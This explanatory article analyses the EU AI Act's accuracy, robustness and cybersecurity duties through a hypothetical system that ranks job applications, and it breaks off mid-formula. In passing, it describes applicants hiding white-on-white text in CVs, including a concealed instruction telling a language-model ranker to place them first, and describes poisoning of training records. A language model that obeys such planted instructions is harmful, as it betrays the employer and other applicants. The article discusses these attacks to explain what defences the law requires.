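# Security, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and backup as legal requirements for AI systems

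## What the requirements are and who must meet them

Technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence that a European Union expert group set out in 2019. An AI system meets it if it can resist attack, has a plan for when something goes wrong, and gives results that are accurate, reliable and reproducible. This was only advice at first, but much of it is now law under the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, a company that releases an AI system for a sensitive purpose such as hiring will have to show that the system complies.

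### The 2019 Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI was a panel of outside specialists appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Volunteers tested an accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019, and in July 2020 the group issued a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, for organisations that want to assess their own systems.

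The Guidelines connect robustness to the prevention of harm. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guide for researchers, quotes their definition, under which developers should take a preventive approach to risk so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". Systems should do so even if their surroundings change or other agents, human or artificial, act against them. The requirement has four parts.

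*Resilience to attack and security* concerns deliberate attempts to make the system fail or serve someone other than its owner. Like any software, an AI system has weaknesses that attackers can exploit. It is also open to attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data or extracting the model.

*Fallback plan and general safety* covers what happens when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. The system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stop and ask for a human operator. The level of protection required depends on how much harm the system could do.

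*Accuracy* is an AI system's ability to make correct judgements when it sorts, predicts, recommends or decides. Where occasional errors are unavoidable, the system should be able to indicate how likely they are.

*Reliability and reproducibility* share a heading but are different properties. A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations. A reproducible system behaves the same way when somebody repeats a test under the same conditions, even if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

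These parts overlap a good deal in practice. For example, poisoned training data is a security failure, but its only visible symptom may be a loss of accuracy. The remedy may be to go back to an earlier model, which falls under the fallback plan.

### The AI Act as a product-safety law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but its method comes from the EU's laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. These laws state in general terms what a product must achieve (the "essential requirements"). The manufacturer shows that the product meets these requirements before it is sold or used, through a procedure called conformity assessment, and public authorities police the market afterwards. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request,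 supply the engineering detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The method is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can test whether a lift's brake holds, but two competent recruiters may well disagree about whether a ranking of job applicants is correct.

The essential requirements for AI systems are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, list the risks that the requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack by third parties, and lack of transparency. Most of these are problems of technical robustness.

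The requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices at the top to systems of minimal or no risk at the bottom. Article 15 does not require a program that recommends films, for example, to be accurate.

#### Provider and deployer

The provider must meet the requirements. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. Deployers have lighter duties, chiefly to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and monitor how it works. An organisation can be both provider and deployer, for example when an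 employer uses a ranking tool that its own staff wrote.

A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on someone else's, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

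The requirements depend heavily on what the Act calls the "intended purpose" of a system. The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 6* gives the definition, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises its tool for hiring in every trade therefore widens the range of situations in which the tool must work.

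#### Two routes to high-risk status

Some AI systems are high-risk because of EU product law. A system falls into this group if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or is intended as a safety component of such a product, and if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

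The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems used solely for user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, in aspects unrelated to safety, are not safety components. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still is one. The route also excludes products that need third-party assessment only because of, for example, radio interference that harms nobody. Machinery is no longer covered by the main scheme. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

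The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, including education, credit scoring, biometric identification and employment. An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before release, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The exception never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate things such as work performance, reliability or behaviour.

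### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products, but Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The footnotes of the amending regulation date Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the legislators adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, which cannot be right.

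The requirements were delayed because harmonised standards, guidance and, in some member states, supervisory authorities were not yet in place. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification. They called on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but they did not make the new dates depend on it, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

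The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers the type and model rather than each copy, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may go on selling others of the same design without any new obligation. A ranking system that reached its first European customer in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15. The benefit to software providers is less clear, since software seldom stays the same for long. Under the recital, the grace period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", while under the article it ends only with "significant changes", and a routine monthly update may fall somewhere between. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

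### A system that ranks job applications

Suppose a software company trains a model on several years of hiring records and sells the finished system, under its own name, to a chain of shops. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The chain has three thousand applications for forty posts. The system scores each CV against the job description and gives the recruiters a ranked list. They can read as far down the list as they like, but in practice they start at the top and stop when the interview slots are full.

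Annex III, as published by the Future of Life Institute, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system. That tool takes in CVs, skills, education, past placements and "cognitive, social and emotional competencies", and produces scores, a top five, or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still regards it as high-risk because the scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification.

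The European Commission exempts related software that schedules interviews, confirms a bar membership against the official register, or audits past hiring on anonymised data. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV is outside the listed use altogether, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees it. A closer case is a system that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission exempts this too, calling it a narrow procedural task but citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The ranking system is unlikely to be exempt as preparation for the recruiter's judgement. It influences the outcome, and it also evaluates how well named individuals are likely to perform at work. That evaluation is profiling on almost any reading, and profiling rules out the exception.

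The software company must meet the requirements. Each of the four parts of the 2019 Guidelines corresponds to a way its product could go wrong.

The first risk is an attack on the system. An applicant can paste the job advertisement into a CV in white text on a white background, which the software reads but the recruiter doesn't see. If the system runs on a language model, the hidden text might instead be an instruction to put this candidate at the top. Someone with access to the hiring records could also alter them before the company next trains the model, which would skew every later ranking.

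A system can fail without being attacked. For example, the company might install an update on a Sunday night that causes the system to give every CV in one common file format a score of zero from Monday, and the recruiters might not notice until Thursday. How serious this is depends on whether the company kept the previous version and can restore it, whether the chain can go back to reading applications by hand, and whether anyone can tell which applicants the system wrongly discarded in the meantime. Someone should have arranged for all three long before the update.

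Inaccuracy may be harder to notice than either. The hiring records show whom earlier recruiters chose, and if those recruiters avoided people with gaps in their careers, the model will learn to avoid them too. It will still appear highly accurate when tested against the old decisions. The Commission has this kind of harm in mind for such tools, which might, for example, rank women or disabled applicants lower or drop them from the list.

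Reliability problems appear when the chain uses the system on cases unlike those on which it worked well. The system may rank shop assistants sensibly but accountants badly, or place the same CV tenth in one file format and four-hundredth in another. Reproducibility matters most after a decision has been made. If a rejected applicant complains six months later and the chain runs the application again, the rank may be different because the model has changed or because the program involves chance. The European Commission notes, with hiring as one of its examples, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. An employer that cannot recreate the ranking has very little evidence to give the applicant or a court.

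## How ethical principles became legal duties

Article 15 covers most of the ways the ranking system could go wrong, but some more strictly than others. The software company must protect its product against attacks and faults, but may choose whether to build in a backup. The article does not expressly require rankings to be reproducible. These differences arose between 2019 and 2024, while officials and legislators were turning the expert group's advice into a statute.

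### What the article requires and what it permits

The enacted text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs. The subject of their sentences is nearly always the AI system, which "shall" have some property, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for ensuring that it does. "Shall" marks a duty and "may" a permission. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, applied this rule to each sentence of Articles 8 to 15. They discarded permissions and statements that impose no separate duty on a provider or deployer, which left 87 duties, eight of them in Article 15.

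The AI Act's recitals are not legally binding, but they help clarify what its provisions mean. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, expect courts to start from the recitals because the EU's Court of Justice has given recitals great weight in the past.

Paragraph 1 contains the central duty, which requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. It sets no figure for that level. Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 8 makes both binding considerations.

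*Paragraph 2* requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities (the public institutes responsible for measurement). It sets no deadline, and the provider's own duties apply whether or not these benchmarks and methods are ready.

*Paragraph 3* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change the levels of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The software company would have to tell the chain of shops which measure it used and what its system scored. If it knows that scanned CVs produce worse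 rankings, it would have to disclose that too.

*Paragraph 4* deals with robustness. Systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to that end. The paragraph allows, but does not require, providers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, gives the example of a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its preset boundaries.

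A provider may therefore do without a backup, but it must still make its system as resilient as possible. It can choose the means, and it has to show that its choice was good enough. Suppose the Sunday-night update ruins the rankings and the software company cannot return to the previous version because it never kept one. Storing old versions is cheap and ordinary practice, so it is hard to see how the company could argue that its system was as resilient as possible.

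Under the rest of paragraph 4, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs.

*Paragraph 5* deals with cybersecurity. Systems "shall be resilient" against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit a weakness and change the system's use, output or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures against a list of AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning. "Where appropriate" makes the list conditional, but a provider that does not address a listed attack will need a reason why that attack does not matter for its system.

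The Act does not define an AI-specific vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness disappears when the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. White text copied from the job advertisement would fool a simple keyword counter as easily as a trained model, so under this test that weakness is not specific to AI. A hidden instruction to a language model would have no effect on a keyword counter, so that weakness is specific to AI. The software company must address both, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers every kind of system vulnerability. The test is less helpful for "model flaws", the last item on the list. The other items are attacks, while a flaw is something an attacker uses, and the term has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues read it as any flaw that makes an AI-specific weakness exploitable.

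Another difficulty is that the duties apply to systems, whereas most research on robustness concerns models. Besides its model, a system that ranks job applicants contains software that extracts text from files, a database and a screen for recruiters. If the extraction software loses the second page of every CV, even the best model will rank the applicants badly. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component separately and then derive the performance of the whole system. The article only partly supports this conclusion, because paragraph 5 lists training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately, but nothing in the article prescribes how to combine the results. Components that pass their own tests can still fail when they are used together.

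### From the 2019 Guidelines to the final text

The 2019 Guidelines treated resistance to attack as one part of technical robustness. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 still included it under "robustness and accuracy". According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's proposal of April 2021 was the first official document to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately and to place resistance to attack under cybersecurity.

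The change already appears in a draft that leaked to the press about a week before the proposal came out. The Next Web's *EU commission to take hard-line stance against ‘high-risk’ AI* (2021) credits a Politico journalist with obtaining it. The draft, the European Commission's *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021), still had alternative wordings in square brackets. Its Article 12 had one paragraph for robustness and another for "security", which covered attempts by "malicious third parties" to alter a system. The proposal changed "malicious" to "unauthorised". The new wording matters for the ranking system, because an applicant who hides keywords in a CV wants a job and may bear no malice.

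Recital 27, which summarises the Guidelines, keeps the old arrangement by treating resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of technical robustness. The article covers such attacks under cybersecurity instead.

The final text distinguishes faults from attacks by intention, so it can treat technically identical cases differently. Suppose one applicant's word processor accidentally leaves a block of old text in the file, in white on a white background, and another applicant deliberately hides the job advertisement in the same way. The software reads both files in the same way, and the same filter would catch both. The first case is a fault under paragraph 4 and the second is an attack under paragraph 5, but the provider will often be unable to tell which has occurred.

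The leaked draft also made technical redundancy mandatory. Under its Article 12, providers "shall" achieve robustness through technical redundancy solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks, although backup or fail-safe plans remained optional. The published proposal used "may" instead. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table of negotiating positions, confirms that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) all used "may". No official draft made redundancy compulsory. However, *Article 15*, an unofficial web page from the software firm INNOQ, has "shall be achieved" in what it presents as the legal text.

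| | Leaked draft, April 2021 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council position, December 2022 | Parliament position, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to faults | "high level" of robustness | "resilient" | "resilient" | "as resilient as possible" | "as resilient as possible" |
| Redundancy | shall | may | may | may | may |
| Organisational measures for robustness | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | required | required |
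| Resilience to attack | "high level" of security | "resilient" | "resilient" | "resilient" | "resilient" |

The softer verb makes engineering sense because duplicating components protects against only some failures. A second copy of a model will take over if a server crashes, but if the first copy ranks applicants in the wrong order, the second will too. A general duty to duplicate components would therefore have forced some providers to pay for protection they did not need.

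The Parliament added much of the wording that makes the final text stricter than the proposal, including "as resilient as possible" and the organisational measures. It also lengthened the list of attacks and required providers to "detect, respond to, resolve" attacks as well as prevent and control them. Article 15 leaves out the Parliament's amendments that would have required security by design and by default, given the EU's cybersecurity agency a role, and protected against people who manipulate the inputs from which a system learns while in use. A demand that accuracy statements be clear and free of misleading claims moved to recital 74, where it is only a recommendation.

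Two stricter rules in the leaked draft were later dropped. Providers would have had to ensure that their systems performed at the declared level of accuracy, and the systems would have had to alert users whenever they fell below it. The final article requires the provider to declare a level of accuracy and to achieve an appropriate level, but does not expressly link the two.

Of the four parts of the 2019 requirement, the binding text covers resilience to attack in the most detail. It also requires providers to achieve a level of accuracy and declare a figure for it. The fallback plan became two separate provisions. Paragraph 4 permits backups and fail-safe plans, while Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Someone must therefore be able to stop the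 ranking system, but the law largely lets the provider choose the means of carrying on without it.

Article 15 retains reliability as a duty to perform "consistently" but does not mention reproducibility. The White Paper had still called for reproducible outcomes, but the 2021 proposal omitted this, so providers and applicants now have to look for indirect support in other articles.

### The level required

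Article 15 describes how good a system must be in three ways. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while a system must also be "as resilient as possible" to faults and "resilient" to attacks. A provider needs to know whether these are different standards.

Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and the later paragraphs as its application. On their reading, the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible, so a provider cannot argue that a lower level was appropriate. For cybersecurity, the system need only be resilient, which they take to be a slightly lower standard. They explain that providers can mostly control errors and faults but not attacks by outsiders. Nobody can foresee every attack, and attackers adapt to each new defence, so complete protection is impossible even against a known type of attack.

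The drafting history weakens this explanation. Until June 2023 the word was "resilient" in both places. The Parliament then strengthened the paragraph on faults but left the corresponding words in the paragraph on attacks alone, though it amended other parts of that paragraph. It also gave providers a longer list of attacks to deal with, which would be odd if it had meant to hold them to a lower standard against attackers. The difference may be an accident of amendment, but the words are now law, and a court could give effect to them whatever their origin.

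The explanation also fits some systems better than others. Three thousand people competing for forty posts have an obvious motive to influence the ranking, and hiding keywords is a familiar way to do it. The software company can foresee such manipulation more easily than a rare fault in a file converter, so a lower duty of care for manipulation would be hard to justify.

In practice, other provisions bring the two standards closer together. Article 8 limits a provider's duties according to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) interprets the latter as good practice that is widely accepted at a given time. A provider therefore need not adopt a defence that has worked only in a laboratory, but it cannot ignore one that most of its competitors use.

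Article 9, on risk management, sets two further limits. Providers must strike an appropriate balance between the measures for different requirements, which matters because training a model to withstand disturbed inputs can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. They may also leave residual risk if it is acceptable, so "as resilient as possible" cannot mean free of faults. Nolte and colleagues add that, because risk management must continue for as long as the system is in use, the provider must regularly reassess the appropriate level. A ranking system that met the standard in 2028 could fall short in 2031 with the same code if accepted practice has changed.

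Cost is a more likely source of disagreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, expressly allows organisations to consider the cost of implementation when they choose security measures. Article 15 of the AI Act has no such wording. If a measure would halve a rare file-reading error but double the price of the software, a company would have a reasonable argument for leaving it out under the cybersecurity standard, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Its argument would be weaker under "as resilient as possible", so the difference in wording could decide a case.

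### Conflicting and missing definitions

The AI Act does not define robustness, which Nolte and colleagues describe as a new term in EU legislation. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a European system of security certificates, had already defined cybersecurity as all activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. These threats can be accidental, so an employee who deletes a database by mistake creates both a cybersecurity problem under the 2019 law and a robustness problem under Article 15 of the AI Act.

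Article 42 of the AI Act links the two laws. A high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict, since this seems to bring the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition of cybersecurity into the AI Act. In practice, a provider risks reading too much into its certificate. Even if the certifier examined protection against accidental data loss, the presumption covers only cybersecurity, and the provider must still show separately that its system is robust.

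Paragraph 1 also depends on two terms that the Act leaves open, one of which is "lifecycle". Elsewhere the Act refers to a system's "lifetime", which may mean the same thing. Alternatively, a lifetime may be the period of use, and a lifecycle may run from the first design to the final shutdown. Demanding full accuracy from a half-built prototype would make little sense, and Article 2 already exempts development and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the broader word means providers should consider the requirements during design instead of checking for them at the end. This reading is sensible and adds no work for a careful provider.

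The other term is "consistently". Machine-learning researchers often measure a system's stability by the variance of its scores over time (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose one ranking system is 90, 91, 89 and 90 per cent accurate in four successive months, and another is 99, 81, 98 and 82 per cent accurate. Both average 90 per cent, but the variance is 0.5 for the first and 72.5 for the second. Under the second system, an applicant's chance of a correct assessment depends heavily on the month in which she applies. Some variation is unavoidable, for instance because training starts from random values, and the Act sets no limit on it. Low variance is not enough by itself, since a system that is 60 per cent accurate every month has zero variance.

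Finally, paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as rules on who may open the training data and what staff should do when they suspect an intrusion. The GDPR and the NIS 2 Directive, which sets security duties for important sectors, require both kinds, and scholars criticised the omission while the Act was under negotiation. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether the concept of cybersecurity already implies organisational measures. They see a partial remedy in Article 26, which requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use a system as instructed.

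That does little about a careless provider. The chain of shops can control its recruiters' passwords, but not who at the software company can alter the hiring records before the next training run. The GDPR fills much of the gap for this product because the records contain personal data, but it would not protect a system trained only on machine readings. The omission probably has the same origin as the difference between the two levels of resilience, since the Parliament added organisational measures to the paragraph on faults and nobody added them to the paragraph on attacks.

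### Whether vagueness is a defect

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 because it sets general objectives without metrics or thresholds, leaving providers unsure what they must demonstrate. Their analysis also explains why legislators could hardly have set metrics or thresholds. They argue that assessing robustness requires specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand, and that both depend on the use, the data and the model.

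AI systems face different risks and so need different tests, as two published studies of medical image classifiers illustrate. Both classifiers used the same general type of neural network to look for disease. The kidney cancer classifier analysed images of tissue samples. Its developers were concerned about deliberate tampering, so they tested it against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The tuberculosis classifier analysed chest X-rays. Its developers wanted to know whether it would work on a different population, so they trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American images as well. A statutory test designed for either classifier would have missed the main risk to the other. If two such similar systems need different tests, no single threshold could work for all AI systems, which range from software that ranks job applicants to surgical robots.

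Flexible wording is also useful because techniques change faster than statutes, and a threshold fixed in 2024 might by now be trivial or irrelevant. Schnitzer and colleagues consider the lack of detail on accuracy and robustness deliberate and consistent with the usual method of EU product law. They note that Article 15 is more explicit about attacks than about accuracy or robustness. Their classification is by four engineers from one institution, so it is better evidence of how practitioners read the Act than of how a court will.

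This flexibility has drawbacks for both those who must comply and those whom the law protects. A provider that chooses its own metric can choose one that makes its system look good. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking", by analogy with developers who search for the fairness measure on which their model scores best. Tamponi and colleagues fear superficial compliance if the standards turn out as general as the law. They propose keeping the law general and adding layers beneath it: common principles, then standards for particular fields, then a regularly updated collection of recommended tests to which providers can contribute.

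Leaving the required level of performance open is defensible, because systems differ and a fixed number would soon be wrong. There is no such justification for the uncertainty about "lifecycle", organisational measures and which definition of cybersecurity applies. The answers to these questions are the same for hospitals and recruiters, and legislators could have settled each in a sentence.

The Commission could still settle some of them. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. In May 2026 Schnitzer and colleagues listed guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, among the documents that might still refine the requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification help the software company find out that its ranking system is high-risk, but the company still has to work out how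 robust the system must be.

### The same principles elsewhere

Similar principles appear in several international frameworks, most of which place no direct legal duty on companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles recommend that AI systems be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, including under foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The revised version also calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm. This provision is closer to the fallback plan in the 2019 Guidelines than anything in Article 15 is, but it is only a recommendation to governments and to those who build and run AI systems.

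The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary too. It divides the subject differently. Accuracy and robustness belong to a characteristic called "valid and reliable", while "secure and resilient" covers both deliberate attacks and unexpected adverse events, so the accidental and the deliberate white text would largely fall under one heading. The framework is also more practical than the Act because it lists activities for measuring and managing each risk.

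The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it. Article 12 requires them to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures could include quality and security requirements. A rejected applicant could not rely on Article 12 against the software company unless her country had passed a law to implement it.

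South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, binds companies directly, and its "high-impact" category includes systems used in hiring. Operators of such systems must take measures to secure safety and reliability, including a risk management plan, human supervision and documentation. These duties mainly concern how the company manages the system. Unlike EU law, the Korean law does not require a declared level of accuracy or list attacks to guard against. A Korean employer would therefore know that a plan existed for the ranking system's risks, while an employer in the EU should also receive a figure for how often the system is right.

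## Measuring accuracy and robustness to faults and changed conditions

The accuracy figure an employer in the EU receives for a system that ranks job applications depends on what the provider counts as a right answer and whose applications it uses in the test. Two companies could honestly test the same system on the same applications and declare accuracies of 97 and 53 per cent because they define a right answer differently.

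### What the provider must declare

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. The AI Act uses the term more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request for harmonised standards. In that request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The provider therefore chooses its own metrics, but it must report them in two documents with different readers.

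Article 15 requires the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, to state the system's accuracy levels and metrics. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires them to state the system's performance for the specific persons or groups on whom the deployer will use it, but only "when appropriate".

The technical documentation is for the authorities and any notified body that assesses the system. Annex IV lists its contents, and AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, identifies the points on accuracy in a non-binding guide. Under point 2(g), the provider must describe its tests, test data and metrics, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Point 3 covers the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for particular groups. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system (point 4) and how it will evaluate performance after release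 (point 9).

Point 3 lacks the words "when appropriate", although all of Annex IV applies only as far as it is relevant to the system. The software company could therefore hold figures showing that its product ranks older applicants less accurately, keep them ready for an authority, and leave them out of the instructions for the chain of shops. Omitting them would be hard to defend for a hiring tool, because the chain makes the decisions and has to monitor the system, and because unequal treatment of groups is one of the main reasons such tools are classed as high-risk.

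Harmonised standards will give some guidance on the choice of metrics. AESIA expects this guidance in prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate, non-sector-specific draft on accuracy, prEN 18229-4. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to describe how to select, validate and document metrics. They doubt that the standards will settle which errors are acceptable, because standards bodies usually avoid such questions and experts disagree about the answers.

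### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Suppose experienced recruiters read all 3,000 applications to the chain of shops and judge 150 applicants suitable for interview. The software company has two versions of its system. The strict version shortlists 100 people, of whom 80 are suitable. The generous version shortlists 300, of whom 135 are suitable.

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all applications that the system correctly shortlists or rejects. *Precision* is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable. *Recall* is the share of suitable people who are shortlisted. The last column of the table shows the figures for a program that rejects everybody.

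| | Strict version | Generous version | Rejects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 80 | 135 | 0 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 20 | 165 | 0 |
| Suitable people missed | 70 | 15 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Precision | 80% | 45% | undefined |
| Recall | 53% | 90% | 0% |

The program that rejects everybody has higher overall accuracy than the generous version. This happens whenever one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Since melanoma is very rare in the general population, a program that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well. AESIA recommends comparing a system with a trivial program of this kind, but never as the only comparison.

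The choice between the two real versions depends on whose losses count. The chain has forty posts to fill, and the strict version gives it 80 suitable people with few unsuitable applications to read. But it gives a suitable applicant little better than an even chance of being selected. The paying customer will tend to prefer precision, while the applicants whom the Act is meant to protect need recall. A provider that declares only the 97 per cent has resolved this conflict in its customer's favour without disclosing it.

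Some metrics combine precision (P) and recall (R) in one number. The most common is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The developer sets β, and a larger value gives recall more weight. The strict version scores higher when β = 1 (0.64 to 0.60), but the generous version scores higher when β = 2 (0.75 to 0.57). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, so an auditor who sees only the final score will struggle to tell which errors the developer cared about. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids this problem and requires no extra work.

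A system is well *calibrated* if its scores match actual outcomes, so that about 80 per cent of the applicants given an 80 per cent chance of being suitable are suitable. If recruiters find only 120 of 200 such applicants suitable, or 60 per cent, anyone relying on the score will overestimate the applicants' chances. The ranking may still be perfect, because subtracting twenty points from every score would not change the order. Calibration can also differ between groups. If a score of 60 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of being suitable for men and an 80 per cent chance for women, a single cut-off holds women to a stricter standard.

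Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, suggest calibration across groups as one kind of evidence for a system that scores applicants. Working with an Italian bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for developers of recruitment software. Several concern the test labels, such as how the provider chose them, who judged the applications and whether those people knew the field. The answers matter for every metric here because each compares the system with somebody's judgement.

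Precision and recall need a cut-off, but the chain's recruiters get a ranked list and start at the top. AESIA works through a similar product, which ranks employees for promotion, and chooses a metric called discounted cumulative gain. In its simplest form, each suitable person adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to the total. A suitable person in first place adds 1, one in third place 0.5 and one in fifteenth place 0.25. This suits recruiters who stop reading when the interview slots are full, but the metric is much less sensitive to errors further down the list. Moving a suitable applicant from first place to second lowers the total by 0.37, while moving one from 400th to 2,000th lowers it by about 0.02. A provider that uses this metric should therefore report recall as well.

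### How much a test result proves

Suppose the company tests its system on 1,000 applications that it did not use in training, and 950 of the results are right. Another thousand applications would have given a slightly different count, so the true rate may be a little above or below 95 per cent. A confidence interval shows by how much. Wilson's method, which also works for small samples and for proportions close to 100 per cent, gives the two ends of the interval as

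[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

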